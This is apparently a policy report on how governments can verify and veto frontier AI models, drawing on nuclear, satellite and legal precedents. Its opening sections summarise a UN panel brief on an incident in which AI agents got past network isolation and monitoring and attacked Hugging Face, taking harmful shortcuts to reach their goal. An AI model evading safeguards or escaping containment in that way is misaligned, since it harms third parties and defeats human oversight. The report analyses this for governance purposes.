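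| Network isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and response all failed | Probably the companies' own accounts for the most part, since METR's terms excluded the effectiveness of safeguards | To set basic security rules for testing agents |
| Greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and conceal what it does | Wider research, with the incident as an example | To demand stronger safeguards for more capable models |
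| Stopping this incident does not show that humans will keep control of more capable agents | The Panel's own inference | To prepare for failures, though without any estimate of how likely they are |

None of the listed sources is confidential, and nothing else the UN has said about the brief suggests that the Panel saw OpenAI's private records. The Panel also has no evident power to demand them. The UN says it may form working groups and consult outside experts informally, whereas nuclear inspectors have the right to enter a plant. Guterres responded to the brief by encouraging experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the Panel, so it may learn more if they agree to.

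A government should be careful about treating the UN brief as independent confirmation of OpenAI's disclosures or METR's report. The brief relied on both, and METR's report relied on transcripts from OpenAI. If OpenAI's records were incomplete, all three could share the same gap. Hugging Face's account is a better check because Hugging Face was the victim of the attack and had its own records.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI declined to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, but it was less cautious elsewhere. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which news outlets picked up. It is hard to know what evidence would show this claim to be wrong. The more specific finding, that four kinds of safeguard failed together in one incident,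 is more useful to an official who has to write a rule, though it is less quotable.

Based on that finding, Kenya could reasonably require any AI agents its ministries buy to run on isolated networks, with passwords that give access only to what each task requires. It could also support international incident reporting, since the Panel notes that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It could not decide from the brief whether OpenAI had repaired its safeguards well enough to run such a test again.

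### Misalignment or misconduct?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel misplaced the blame. They say the agents did what OpenAI built them to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces its rules, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. In their view, calling this misalignment treats a company's misconduct as a technical problem with its software. They would rather start from liability, which gives governments grounds to act without settling whether AI might one day cause a catastrophe.

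They also object to how the Panel interprets the agents' messages. They think a language model's written reasoning is poor evidence of its intentions, because the model writes text that is plausible given its training and the conversation so far. In one passage, the Panel wrote that agents "willingly" risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group.

The Panel addresses some of this in its brief. It explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour, do not imply humanlike minds, and describe results of companies' choices about training, testing and deployment. Tucker and colleagues reply that the rest of the text does not reflect this disclaimer. In its press release, the Panel identifies the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The Panel also considers liability, but thinks courts would face difficult questions about what caused the harm,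 what counts as reasonable care and how to cover losses too large for one firm.

The two sides disagree more about what to do next than about what happened, and a government may need both accounts. If agents trained in the current way tend to look for a way out of their restrictions, a fine alone will not fix that, although it might give OpenAI a reason to. But a government that wants to know whether OpenAI was negligent needs a record of who approved the test, who saw the unauthorised traffic in May and why nobody stopped it. The Panel had little such evidence to summarise, because those questions were outside METR's terms. The critics' case is strongest on this point, but their claim that the agents did not fail "at all" is weaker, because agents that reliably take harmful shortcuts are a problem even when someone else is responsible for them.

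In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues also asked for published declarations of each Panel member's interests and for details of the Panel's funding, which comes from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The UN says that members must disclose conflicts of interest, but outsiders can't check what is disclosed only to the UN. This matters because four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies, as Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

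### What governments did that week

On the day the brief came out, 22 countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, adopted a declaration on the sidelines of the General Assembly. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports their view that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". They called on states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds. They must have negotiated most of the declaration before they could read the brief, so it is unlikely to have persuaded them. More probably, it gave them something to cite afterwards.

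The declaration also illustrates what a government can decide from a general account of the risks. Without knowing how the agents got out of OpenAI's network, a government can conclude that somebody should be able to verify a developer's claims. The harder decisions come later, when the proposed institution has to determine whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

Two days later, on 23 September, the Security Council discussed AI and international security. The Associated Press reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council and warned of the risks. Bengio also attended. The Council has 15 members and can impose obligations on every UN member state, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution.

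The Council's members heard directly from the people who had the most information and the most to gain from how they presented it. The briefing may not have been misleading, and Altman and Amodei had their own reasons to warn governments. But a diplomat who doubted them needed someone else to ask. Having a scientist such as Bengio at the meeting helps only if he has seen evidence other than what the companies chose to show him.

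### Who approves the wording

There are two established ways to control a scientific summary for governments. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists write the underlying report, and governments then approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line and by consensus. A determined government can therefore hold up a sentence, but the scientists can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. For the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio also chaired, more than 100 experts contributed, and governments nominated advisers who could comment on drafts. The text did not need government approval, and the chair had final responsibility for it.

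Governments find it harder to disown a summary they have approved. A minister cannot easily dismiss a finding on climate change as foreign propaganda when her own delegation agreed to the sentence. But approval takes time, and governments sometimes remove content. In Berlin in April 2014, they removed figures from an IPCC summary that showed emissions for countries grouped by income. The figures remained in the longer documents, which far fewer ministers read. Oweke adds that a full IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

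The UN's AI Panel is closer to the Safety Report. The UN says the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the Panel published its brief ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries at the UN before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some say over the Panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. He says richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Thematic briefs are faster to produce than annual reports but get less scientific scrutiny.

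For AI, line-by-line approval would let Kenya insist on a sentence about mobile money fraud, but it would also let the United States resist an unflattering sentence about OpenAI, and China one about DeepSeek. Expert authorship therefore seems better for a brief on a recent incident. The IPCC's practice of publishing reviewers' comments on its drafts with the authors' responses would still be worth copying, because it lets readers see who asked for a change and whether they got it.

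Neither arrangement stops a company from deciding beforehand what a summary's writers may see. OpenAI had restricted what METR's investigators could quote before anyone at the UN started writing. A summary free of political interference can still depend on evidence that an interested party has filtered.

### How much of a secret case must someone see?

British courts have had to decide how much a person must know about secret evidence to answer it. From 2005 the home secretary could impose a control order, without a criminal trial, on someone suspected of involvement in terrorism. The order might confine the suspect to his home for much of the day and restrict whom he could meet. If some of the evidence was secret, a special advocate, who was an independent lawyer with security clearance, read it and argued on the suspect's behalf. After reading it, the advocate could not normally discuss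 the case with him.

In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, decided in June 2009, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that for a hearing to be fair, the person had to know enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions. The government could still hide its sources and the details of its evidence. But if it disclosed only general assertions, and the case depended decisively on what it kept secret, the hearing was unfair however convincing the secret material was. The judges followed a recent ruling of the European Court of Human Rights, which Lord Hoffmann thought mistaken but accepted as binding. The home secretary later revoked AF's order rather than disclose more.

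The reasoning fits a trusted intermediary fairly well. Suppose an inspector examines a new model on behalf of several governments and tells Kenya only that the risk of fraud is low. Kenyan officials know how people use mobile money and which tricks fool them, but they have no reason to mention this if they don't know what the inspector tested. If the inspector tells them that the tests covered bank fraud in English, they can ask for a test in Swahili involving a mobile wallet, without needing to see any successful scam scripts.

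The comparison is limited because AF had a legal right to a fair hearing when the state restricted his liberty, and no court has given governments a similar right over a foreign company's model. The amount of disclosure required also depends on what is at stake. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and claimed discrimination was not entitled to the same minimum disclosure. A state asked to accept a danger to its hospitals has a stronger claim to an explanation than one asked to comment on a routine update, but this is an argument about system design, not existing law.

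In American intelligence briefings, members of Congress can learn a secret and still have little power to act on it. The president must normally report covert actions to the intelligence committees of Congress. In extraordinary circumstances, he can limit the report to eight members, known as the Gang of Eight: the two parties' leaders in each chamber, and the chair and most senior minority member of each intelligence committee. By custom, they come without staff and cannot take notes away or discuss what they heard with colleagues. They do not vote on the operation, and their disapproval does not stop it.

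In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended an even smaller briefing, on a secret surveillance programme run by the National Security Agency. He then wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand so that no typist would see the letter. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult anyone who was, and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in case he ever had to prove his objection. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from the *New York Times* more than two years later.

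Rockefeller knew far more about that programme than most governments know about frontier models, but he had no expert to help him judge it and no way to act on his doubts. The White House could still say that it had informed Congress. Similarly, a developer that briefs 190 ambassadors the night before a release may be able to claim that it consulted the world's governments.

### What a briefing has to contain

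These cases suggest that a briefing can support a decision if it contains at least five things.

1. A claim specific enough to be wrong. "The risk is manageable" fails this test, and so does the statement that safeguarding is unravelling. "Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help" passes.
2. The test behind the claim, and its error rate. A government needs to know who ran the test, on which version of the model, in which languages, and how often that kind of test gives a false alarm or misses a real danger.
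3. An account of what is missing, who removed it, on what ground and for how long. Since 2010, American law has required the president to give reasons for limiting a briefing to the Gang of Eight, and to open it to the full committees within 180 days or explain why not.
4. Dissent, with the reasons for it. The 12–6 vote on the bird flu paper told governments much more than "the board recommends publication" would have done, even without the mutations.
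5. A way to challenge the claim before the decision takes effect. The recipient should be able to consult its own cleared experts, put questions to someone with a duty to answer, and ask for another test.

The closest equivalent most governments have is the document that a developer publishes with a new model, usually called a system card, which describes the tests and safeguards. OpenAI's September post on Astra gave similar information about its decision to release the model, so it is a fair test of the list.

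It does well on the first item, because an outsider could in principle show that Astra does not meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical", or that its safeguards are not sufficient, although people could disagree about what counts as "sufficient".

On the second, the refusal rate is informative, but a government should ask how it was measured. If OpenAI had made 200 attempts, the margin of error from chance alone would be about four percentage points either way, and with 2,000 it would be closer to one. More importantly, an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Astra has other safeguards behind its refusals, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. A government would need the results for persistent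 attackers and for all the safeguards together. Kenya would also want to know whether the tests included attempts in Swahili.

The third item is mostly satisfactory, since most governments would accept OpenAI's reason for withholding the working exploits. But OpenAI alone decided what to leave out, so readers have to trust that it removed dangerous details and not embarrassing ones. An inspector who had seen the full record could confirm this in a sentence.

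A government would want to know whether OpenAI's security staff agreed that the safeguards were sufficient. The post attributes that conclusion to the company as a whole. Companies have understandable reasons not to publish internal arguments, but they could report that a named safety committee was divided, or that an outside tester disagreed, without revealing anything an attacker could use.

The post falls furthest short on the last item. Since it mentions no outside approval, a foreign government that disagreed could not appeal to anyone with the power to delay the launch. A Kenyan official who thought one trick in twelve was too many to let through could write to OpenAI, but the company had no duty to wait for her letter.

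## How can a vote or veto bind whoever keeps the model?

Kenya's objection to a new model could delay the launch only if the developer were bound by a treaty or law, or by a lock that nobody can open without Kenya's help. A determined company or government could break a treaty or law. NATO has used both approaches, legal commitments and locks, for American nuclear weapons.

### Consultation and keys in NATO

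The United States committed nuclear weapons to NATO in July 1953, and the first warheads arrived in Europe in September 1954, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). The host countries had good reason to care when the United States would use the weapons, but American secrecy laws made it hard for them to learn much about its plans.

Between 1958 and 1963 Britain hosted American Thor missiles under a dual-key system. A Royal Air Force officer turned one key to begin the launch, and an American officer turned another to arm the warhead. The United States kept the warheads, but Britain could block a launch by not turning its key. Britain already had nuclear weapons, but it didn't need to know how to build them to withhold a key. Italy and Turkey, which had no nuclear weapons, hosted American Jupiter missiles under a similar system.

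Little protected the American key from a British officer determined to take it. In 1962 the United States began fitting its weapons with locks that need a code, and it keeps the codes. These locks stop a host country from using a weapon without American consent, but they don't give the host a veto over the United States.

A host's key also controlled very little. Britain's key had no effect on American bombers and submarines based elsewhere. Turkey could use its key to stop a launch, but not to keep the missiles in the country. Without consulting the Turkish government, President Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union in October 1962 that he would remove them.

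In the early 1960s American officials proposed a more ambitious arrangement, the Multilateral Force, in which NATO members would jointly control a fleet of surface ships armed with Polaris nuclear missiles. One aim was to give West Germany a larger part in nuclear affairs without letting it have its own nuclear weapons, a prospect that worried other countries. President de Gaulle rejected the plan in January 1963 because he did not want France to depend on American missiles or American control of them. Britain thought the benefits too small for the cost, and West Germany's chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, also had doubts. NATO never adopted the plan.

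Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, then favoured sharing information and planning instead of weapons. At a meeting in February 1966, American officials told allied ministers about US nuclear plans and what they knew of Soviet forces. Ministers could discuss the plans and forces without learning how to build a warhead. That December, NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group, which still meets. At first only seven allies sat on it at a time, four permanently and three in seats that rotated every year. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, the rotation ended in 1979, and every ally now belongs to the group except France, which has chosen to stay out.

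NATO decides nuclear policy by consensus, so Luxembourg can formally block a new policy. But Luxembourg has no key to the weapons, so nothing in them would stop an American president from ordering a strike with American aircraft over its objection. NATO says the allies keep political control of all nuclear decisions while the United States keeps full custody of its weapons in Europe. Countries whose pilots would carry some of the bombs are in a stronger position than Luxembourg because they can keep their aircraft on the ground.

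The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids nuclear-armed states from transferring nuclear weapons or control over them. The United States holds that NATO's arrangements comply because it would hand bombs to allied aircraft only after a decision to go to war, when the treaty would no longer apply. Whether other countries accepted this interpretation is disputed. *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025), from the Russian institute PIR Center, finds evidence only of a tacit understanding that publicly challenging this interpretation would have hindered agreement on the treaty.

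A veto over the use of nuclear weapons is much easier to reconcile with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than an American bomb on a German aircraft, because the holder of a veto can prevent an explosion but cannot cause one. An AI treaty could make the same distinction by forbidding developers to hand over a model's weights while letting other states veto the model's use.

### How Intelsat counted votes

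Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, gave its members votes in proportion to their stakes. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in August 1964. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up two years earlier, managed Intelsat and also cast the American votes.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar, gives the United States' initial share of Intelsat votes as 60.1% and its guaranteed minimum as 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent. The treaty, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), limited later members to a combined 17%, so the founders would always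 keep at least 83% of their original shares. An initial share of 60.1% could therefore fall to 49.9%, short of a majority, while 61% could fall only to 50.6%. The initial American share was therefore probably about 61%.

Under the treaty, the governing committee had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a simple majority of the votes cast was enough for most matters, and the United States had a majority by itself. For fourteen important matters, including budgets, contracts, launches and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. The United States held 61 votes, so these proposals needed at least 73.5. The other members had only 39 votes in total, so they could not pass such a proposal without the United States, and the United States needed at least 12.5 of their votes to pass one.

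Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 votes, which left about 30.5 for the Europeans. If the Europeans all refused, the United States could reach only 69.5 votes with those three countries' support, and the proposal failed. But after 60 days, the margin for some decisions about the first satellites fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5, exactly the number the three countries had. So a united Europe could delay those decisions for two months, after which the United States could go ahead if all three agreed.

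Forethought reports that members made most decisions unanimously. The Americans may have compromised to avoid a dispute, or the other members may have seen little point in starting one. The committee also depended on COMSAT, which managed the design, construction and operation of the satellites under the committee's general policies. A manager in that position can influence a vote by choosing which options to prepare and how to describe them.

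Intelsat is a better precedent for weighted voting than for voting without access to the technology, because its members received a good deal of technology along with their votes. They had free access to inventions and technical data. Under the treaty, the committee was also to spread contracts among members roughly in line with their shares when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. However, American arms-export rules made it difficult for Intelsat to get information from military satellite systems.

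The founding agreement was temporary, and the United States had promised to negotiate a permanent one. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%, regardless of how much the United States used the system. COMSAT's role as manager ended after a transition that lasted until 1979. The allies had accepted a weak position at first in return for a stronger one later. That bargain would be riskier for AI, because allies who gained a stronger vote later could not reverse an early decision to publish a model's weights.

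### A 52% share in an AI project

MacAskill's later paper, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), adapts Intelsat's rules to an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He says the specifics are almost certainly wrong, and gives them so that readers have something definite to criticise.

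The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work, and its members would ban frontier training elsewhere. The United States would get 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the rules. The project would gradually sell the remaining 23% to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

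Most decisions would need a simple majority. If the United States had 52 votes and two allies had 24 each, the United States would win every vote, even when both allies opposed it. Under a two-thirds rule, it would need the support of at least one ally, so the two allies could block a proposal together.

MacAskill's main text requires more than two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or release its weights. Two-thirds of the founding members must also agree. The draft treaty in his appendix leaves out the founding-member requirement. This could be serious, because the voting threshold alone may not restrain the United States at all, depending on who owns the 23%.

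| Who holds the 23% | Votes that count | American share | Can the others block on votes alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States hold all of it | 100 | 52% | Yes, if holders of more than 33.3 refuse |
| Companies hold all of it, or nobody has bought it yet | 77 | 67.5% | No |
| The same, and the reserved 10% carries no votes | 67 | 77.6% | No |

In the first case, the United States and the other founders have 67 votes, just above two-thirds, so everyone else together is just short of a veto. In the second, the United States has more than two-thirds by itself. This could happen on the project's first day if the treaty counts only shares that someone has bought. The third case is possible because the draft reserves equity for countries outside the project but does not list influence over decisions among their benefits.

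The test in the main text would fix much of this. It requires the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so any four could block a major decision however few shares they owned. Intelsat's method, which required a fixed number of votes on top of the largest member's, would also work. If the AI project required 12.5 votes beyond the American share, the number of shares companies had bought would not matter.

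Neither change would do much for Kenya. If nearly every country followed the rules, Kenya's share of the reserved 10% would be well under 0.1% of the project, and only countries with more than 1% of the investment could join the board. MacAskill acknowledges that his list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but he argues that a more inclusive plan may not be feasible, since the United States would otherwise probably decide alone. He may be right, but then the plan mainly gives a few American allies a say.

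He also worries that an international project would be slow and bureaucratic, that more participants would make secrets harder to protect, and that a monopoly on AGI would concentrate power. Forethought acknowledges that AGI would matter much more to armed forces than communications satellites did, so the United States might be less willing to share information about it. But the United States needs its allies more than it did in 1964, when it had the technology to build satellites alone. It now relies on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

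### Buying a say

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would leave development to companies. Individuals, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in them, and each company's home government would regulate it. Bostrom describes this as basically the status quo, and says his reason for proposing it is not that he is especially convinced of it.

Shareholders already vote in companies without having access to their technology. A pension fund can vote at a carmaker's annual meeting without seeing the company's engine designs. But shareholders mostly elect directors and approve a few large transactions, and they do not normally vote on whether to release a product. A government that held shares in an AI company and disliked a model's safeguards might have to wait months for the next annual meeting, and then vote against the directors who had approved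 the release.

Votes would also depend on the type of share. Bostrom gives the example of three classes, with one, ten and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first, while the other two might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI. A government with 900,000 one-vote shares would have fewer votes than a founder with 1,000 shares of the most powerful class. Anyone could therefore earn a return on their money while a small group kept control, although Bostrom would ideally spread both widely.

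American officials can already limit how much foreign shareholders own of companies that matter to national security, how they vote and what information they see. Limiting only the information would protect secrets without taking away foreign shareholders' votes. But officials who worry about foreign influence may well want to limit the votes too.

Bostrom argues that his model would still be fairer than a project run by the American government. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. It would be about 0.96 if all Americans had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any. The difference is small, and he accepts that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence. Charities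 or governments could buy shares for them, although governments that struggle to fund hospitals are unlikely to buy many.

*Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a page on the forum LessWrong, collects objections to the model along with Bostrom's replies. One objection is that governments cannot credibly promise to leave such valuable companies alone. Bostrom answers that this affects whether anyone will adopt the model, not whether it is desirable, and that demand for American bonds shows investors expect the United States to keep its financial promises. The comparison with bonds is weak, because a government that defaults makes its own borrowing more expensive, while one that seizes an AGI company might gain enough to make up for the lost trust. A seizure would also take away foreign shareholders' votes when they most needed them.

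Another objection, from the computer scientist Wei Dai, is that the model would reward founders and early investors for making the world less safe. Bostrom replies that the existing system does not tax people for adding to such risks and that it might be wrong to punish them after the fact, but that governments could still raise taxes on very large gains. A third objection is that the model changes too little, which seems right when it comes to who can stop a release. The company and its home government would each have a veto, but other governments would have to rely on their shares, their own markets, diplomacy or any agreements they had negotiated.

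### Splitting the key

MacAskill's proposal backs up votes with encryption, because half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the American government could take control of it. The project would encrypt the model's weights, if this proves technically feasible, and distribute parts to the founding members. Two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model.

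The easiest way to make a vote or veto binding is to encrypt the whole model file and split the key, which is a secret number. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them can recover it, while any fewer reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five countries should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a formula that equals 7 when x is 0, such as 7 + 3x + 2x². The first country gets the result when x is 1, which is 12. The others get the results when x is 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 21, 34, 51 and 72. The formula contains three unknown numbers, so any three countries can work it out by combining their results. The first three can calculate the secret as 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34, which is 7.

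The first two countries cannot work out the secret from their own shares. If the secret were 8, the third share would be 35, and if it were 100, the third share would be 127. They cannot tell which is right. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with too few shares.

Under a three-of-five rule, any three countries can block decryption by refusing to use their shares, but two cannot, because the other three can decrypt without them. Under a four-of-five rule, any two can block it, and under a five-of-five rule, any one can. In general, if decryption needs *k* of *n* shares, any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block it.

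A higher threshold gives each country more power to refuse, but it also makes losing shares more dangerous. If all five shares were required, losing one would lock everyone out for good. The countries also have to make sure that whoever created the key has not kept it, perhaps by generating the shares jointly so that nobody ever sees the whole key.

Equal shares would not match the votes in MacAskill's plan. Six of the nine founders could decrypt the model over American objections if they had a copy of the encrypted file, and the United States would be unlikely to accept that. One solution is to create twelve shares, give the United States four and the others one each, and require nine to decrypt the model. The eight allies would then be one share short of decrypting it on their own. The United States would need five allies, so any four could block decryption by refusing.

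### Keeping the veto after decryption

A split key protects the weights only while they are encrypted. A computer needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so the key holders must allow decryption before anyone can use it. If the operator then copies the decrypted weights, it can run the model for as long as it likes, even if all five countries vote to stop it and destroy their shares of the key.

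The same problem arises earlier, because training produces the weights on somebody's machines. If the operator can read them there, it can keep an unencrypted version from before the countries received their shares. For the veto to last, secure hardware would have to do at least four things:

1. It would have to keep the weights inside secure enclaves throughout training and use, and never release them in readable form.
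2. It would have to prove to the key holders which software it was running, so that the operator could not replace the program that checks for their permission.
3. It would have to ask for permission again at regular intervals and stop if the answer did not come. Each permission would need a date, or the operator could reuse an old one.
4. It would have to withstand attacks by the owner of the building, unlike the enclaves that the TEE.fail researchers broke into.

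Bostrom suggests a way to do the third. Each of several countries uses its own cryptographic key to sign messages it sends to data centres in the United States. The machines there run only while enough of these messages keep arriving. If there are nine countries and the machines need four messages, five countries can stop sending theirs without any effect. If a sixth stops, only three messages arrive and the machines shut down, so it takes two-thirds of the countries to switch off the model.

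This is closer to the Thor keys than to the Nuclear Planning Group, because the objectors do not need the operator to obey them. These countries could also halt a model that was already running, whereas an officer could withhold a Thor key before a launch but could not recall a missile in flight.

A cable failure or a cyberattack could stop the messages even if no country meant to withhold them. If hospitals depended on the model, a shutdown could hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Countries could also threaten to withhold their messages to win concessions on other issues, such as trade. A delay between the last valid message and the shutdown would leave time to fix an accident, but it would also give the operator time to look for a way around the lock.

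Nobody has publicly demonstrated a system like this on a frontier model. Even if it worked, the operator's staff would still know how they had trained the model, and they could train another with enough chips outside the system's control. The veto would then have delayed the operator by some months and given the other countries a clear warning that it intended to break the agreement. That might be valuable if those countries had another way to put pressure on the operator.

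### Other ways to enforce a refusal

Countries can also make it expensive for a developer to ignore them, or get its own government to compel it.

| Lever | Who has it | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Countries or blocs with many customers | Keep a product out and cost the developer sales | Stop the developer from using the model elsewhere |
| Chip supply | Countries that make advanced chips or the machines for producing them | Slow future training and expansion | Switch off chips the developer already has |
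| Hosting data centres | Countries where the machines are | Cut the power or seize the equipment | Reach copies in other countries |
| Home-state law | The government where the developer is based | Order a delay, a restriction or a shutdown | Reliably protect foreigners whose interests differ |

Restricting market access works best for large blocs such as the European Union, but it is much less useful against a model that the developer does not release. The company could use the model to speed up its own research or supply it only to its government, and a ban on sales in Europe would not affect either use.

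Chip suppliers could influence even a secret project by threatening to stop sales. Forethought describes TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, as currently irreplaceable parts of the supply chain. But chips last for years, so stopping sales would do little to prevent a release planned for next week. The threat would also weaken if the United States built up its own chip industry or stockpiled enough chips. Carrying it out would hurt the suppliers too, since they would lose their best customers. MacAskill includes this threat among the reasons the United States might agree to an international project, but he says many such demands look unlikely unless governments believe AGI is close.

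A country that hosts a data centre can act much faster. It could send in the police or switch off the electricity without needing to understand the model. For this reason, MacAskill would place half of the project's computing power outside the United States, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. The operator could keep a copy of the model at home, though it would still lose computing power. A host that seized the machines might also copy the model's weights, and so gain the technology as well as a veto, unless the hardware keeps the weights out of its reach.

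The law of a developer's home country is the most direct way to bind the developer, because it applies to the people who run the model, as the American directive to Anthropic showed. But the United States would use this power mainly for its own purposes. Other countries could ask it to write their rights into American law, so that a court could order a developer to wait while a foreign objection was pending. Congress could later repeal the law, but only in public, which would give the other countries time to respond.

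Under Bostrom's model, foreign governments might also be able to sue in American courts if the developer were a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can bring such a case. For a listed company, $2 million in shares is enough, so Kenya could probably afford to sue. Winning would be harder because the law gives directors a lot of freedom in balancing the two aims.

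A treaty can support these levers, but countries can usually withdraw from treaties. Intelsat's founding agreement allowed any member to withdraw three months after giving notice. If an AI treaty had the same clause, the United States could withdraw to escape a vote it was about to lose, and would still have the developers and much of the hardware. A longer notice period would help, especially if the other members' keys and kill switches kept working during it. Members could also agree beforehand to close their markets and stop chip sales to any member that left to release a blocked model.

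Kenya has few of these sources of leverage by itself. Its market is fairly small and it makes no advanced chips, so its refusal would count for more as part of a bloc. The European countries that helped found Intelsat negotiated together for this reason. They had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. The Americans still needed their cooperation over ground stations, however, and the Europeans got better terms as a bloc than they could have expected separately.

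## What happened when governments sought a say over Claude Mythos?

The European Union, Britain, India and Japan all have much more leverage than Kenya. In 2026 all four took an interest in Claude Mythos, Anthropic's family of models with unusual hacking skills, but none is known to have tried to stop a release. Anthropic had already decided in April to keep Mythos Preview from the public, so these governments mostly wanted access, either to test it or to let their banks and power companies use it. Only the American government stopped anything, when in June it cut off two newer models that Anthropic had just released.

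Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because attackers could have misused it, but it did not intend to restrict such models permanently. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's plan to develop safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs, try them first on a less risky model, and eventually let customers use models of this class at scale. Willison found the risks credible and thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

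### Britain tests the model and the EU waits

The UK's AI Security Institute published its own test results about a week after Anthropic's announcement. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever done so. But the network had no active defenders or security tools, and setting off an alarm had no consequences, so the institute said it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

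In May the institute tested a later version, which captured the network in six of ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, this version was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system.

British ministers thus had partial confirmation of Anthropic's claims from their own staff, when critics suspected the company of exaggerating. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute had already acted on its findings. Other European governments had nothing comparable. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model. The German agency had learned something about how Mythos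 worked from the talks, but had not been able to test the model.

The Decoder attributes the difference mainly to expertise. The British institute had £100 million of public money, more than 100 technical staff and the freedom to pay above normal government rates. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but rigid pay scales and slow hiring made it hard to recruit specialists. This explanation is plausible, because a developer benefits more from a tester who can find faults that its own staff missed. However, being useful to Anthropic gave Britain no right to test the next model.

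The AI Act did little to help the EU gain a say over Mythos in April. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the act, said the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. The EU's guidelines also count internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there. Even so, a rule that depends on market release may apply least clearly to a model that its developer considers too dangerous to sell.

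Yoshua Bengio told Politico he was deeply concerned that companies, rather than regulators, were deciding how to handle these risks. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had advised on the EU's code of practice, raised a similar concern about private control and called for rules on disclosure and oversight. Neither claimed that Anthropic had made the wrong decision. But even when a company makes a sensible decision on its own, people outside it have no assurance that its next decision, or a competitor's, will be as cautious.

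### Access for defence and access for oversight

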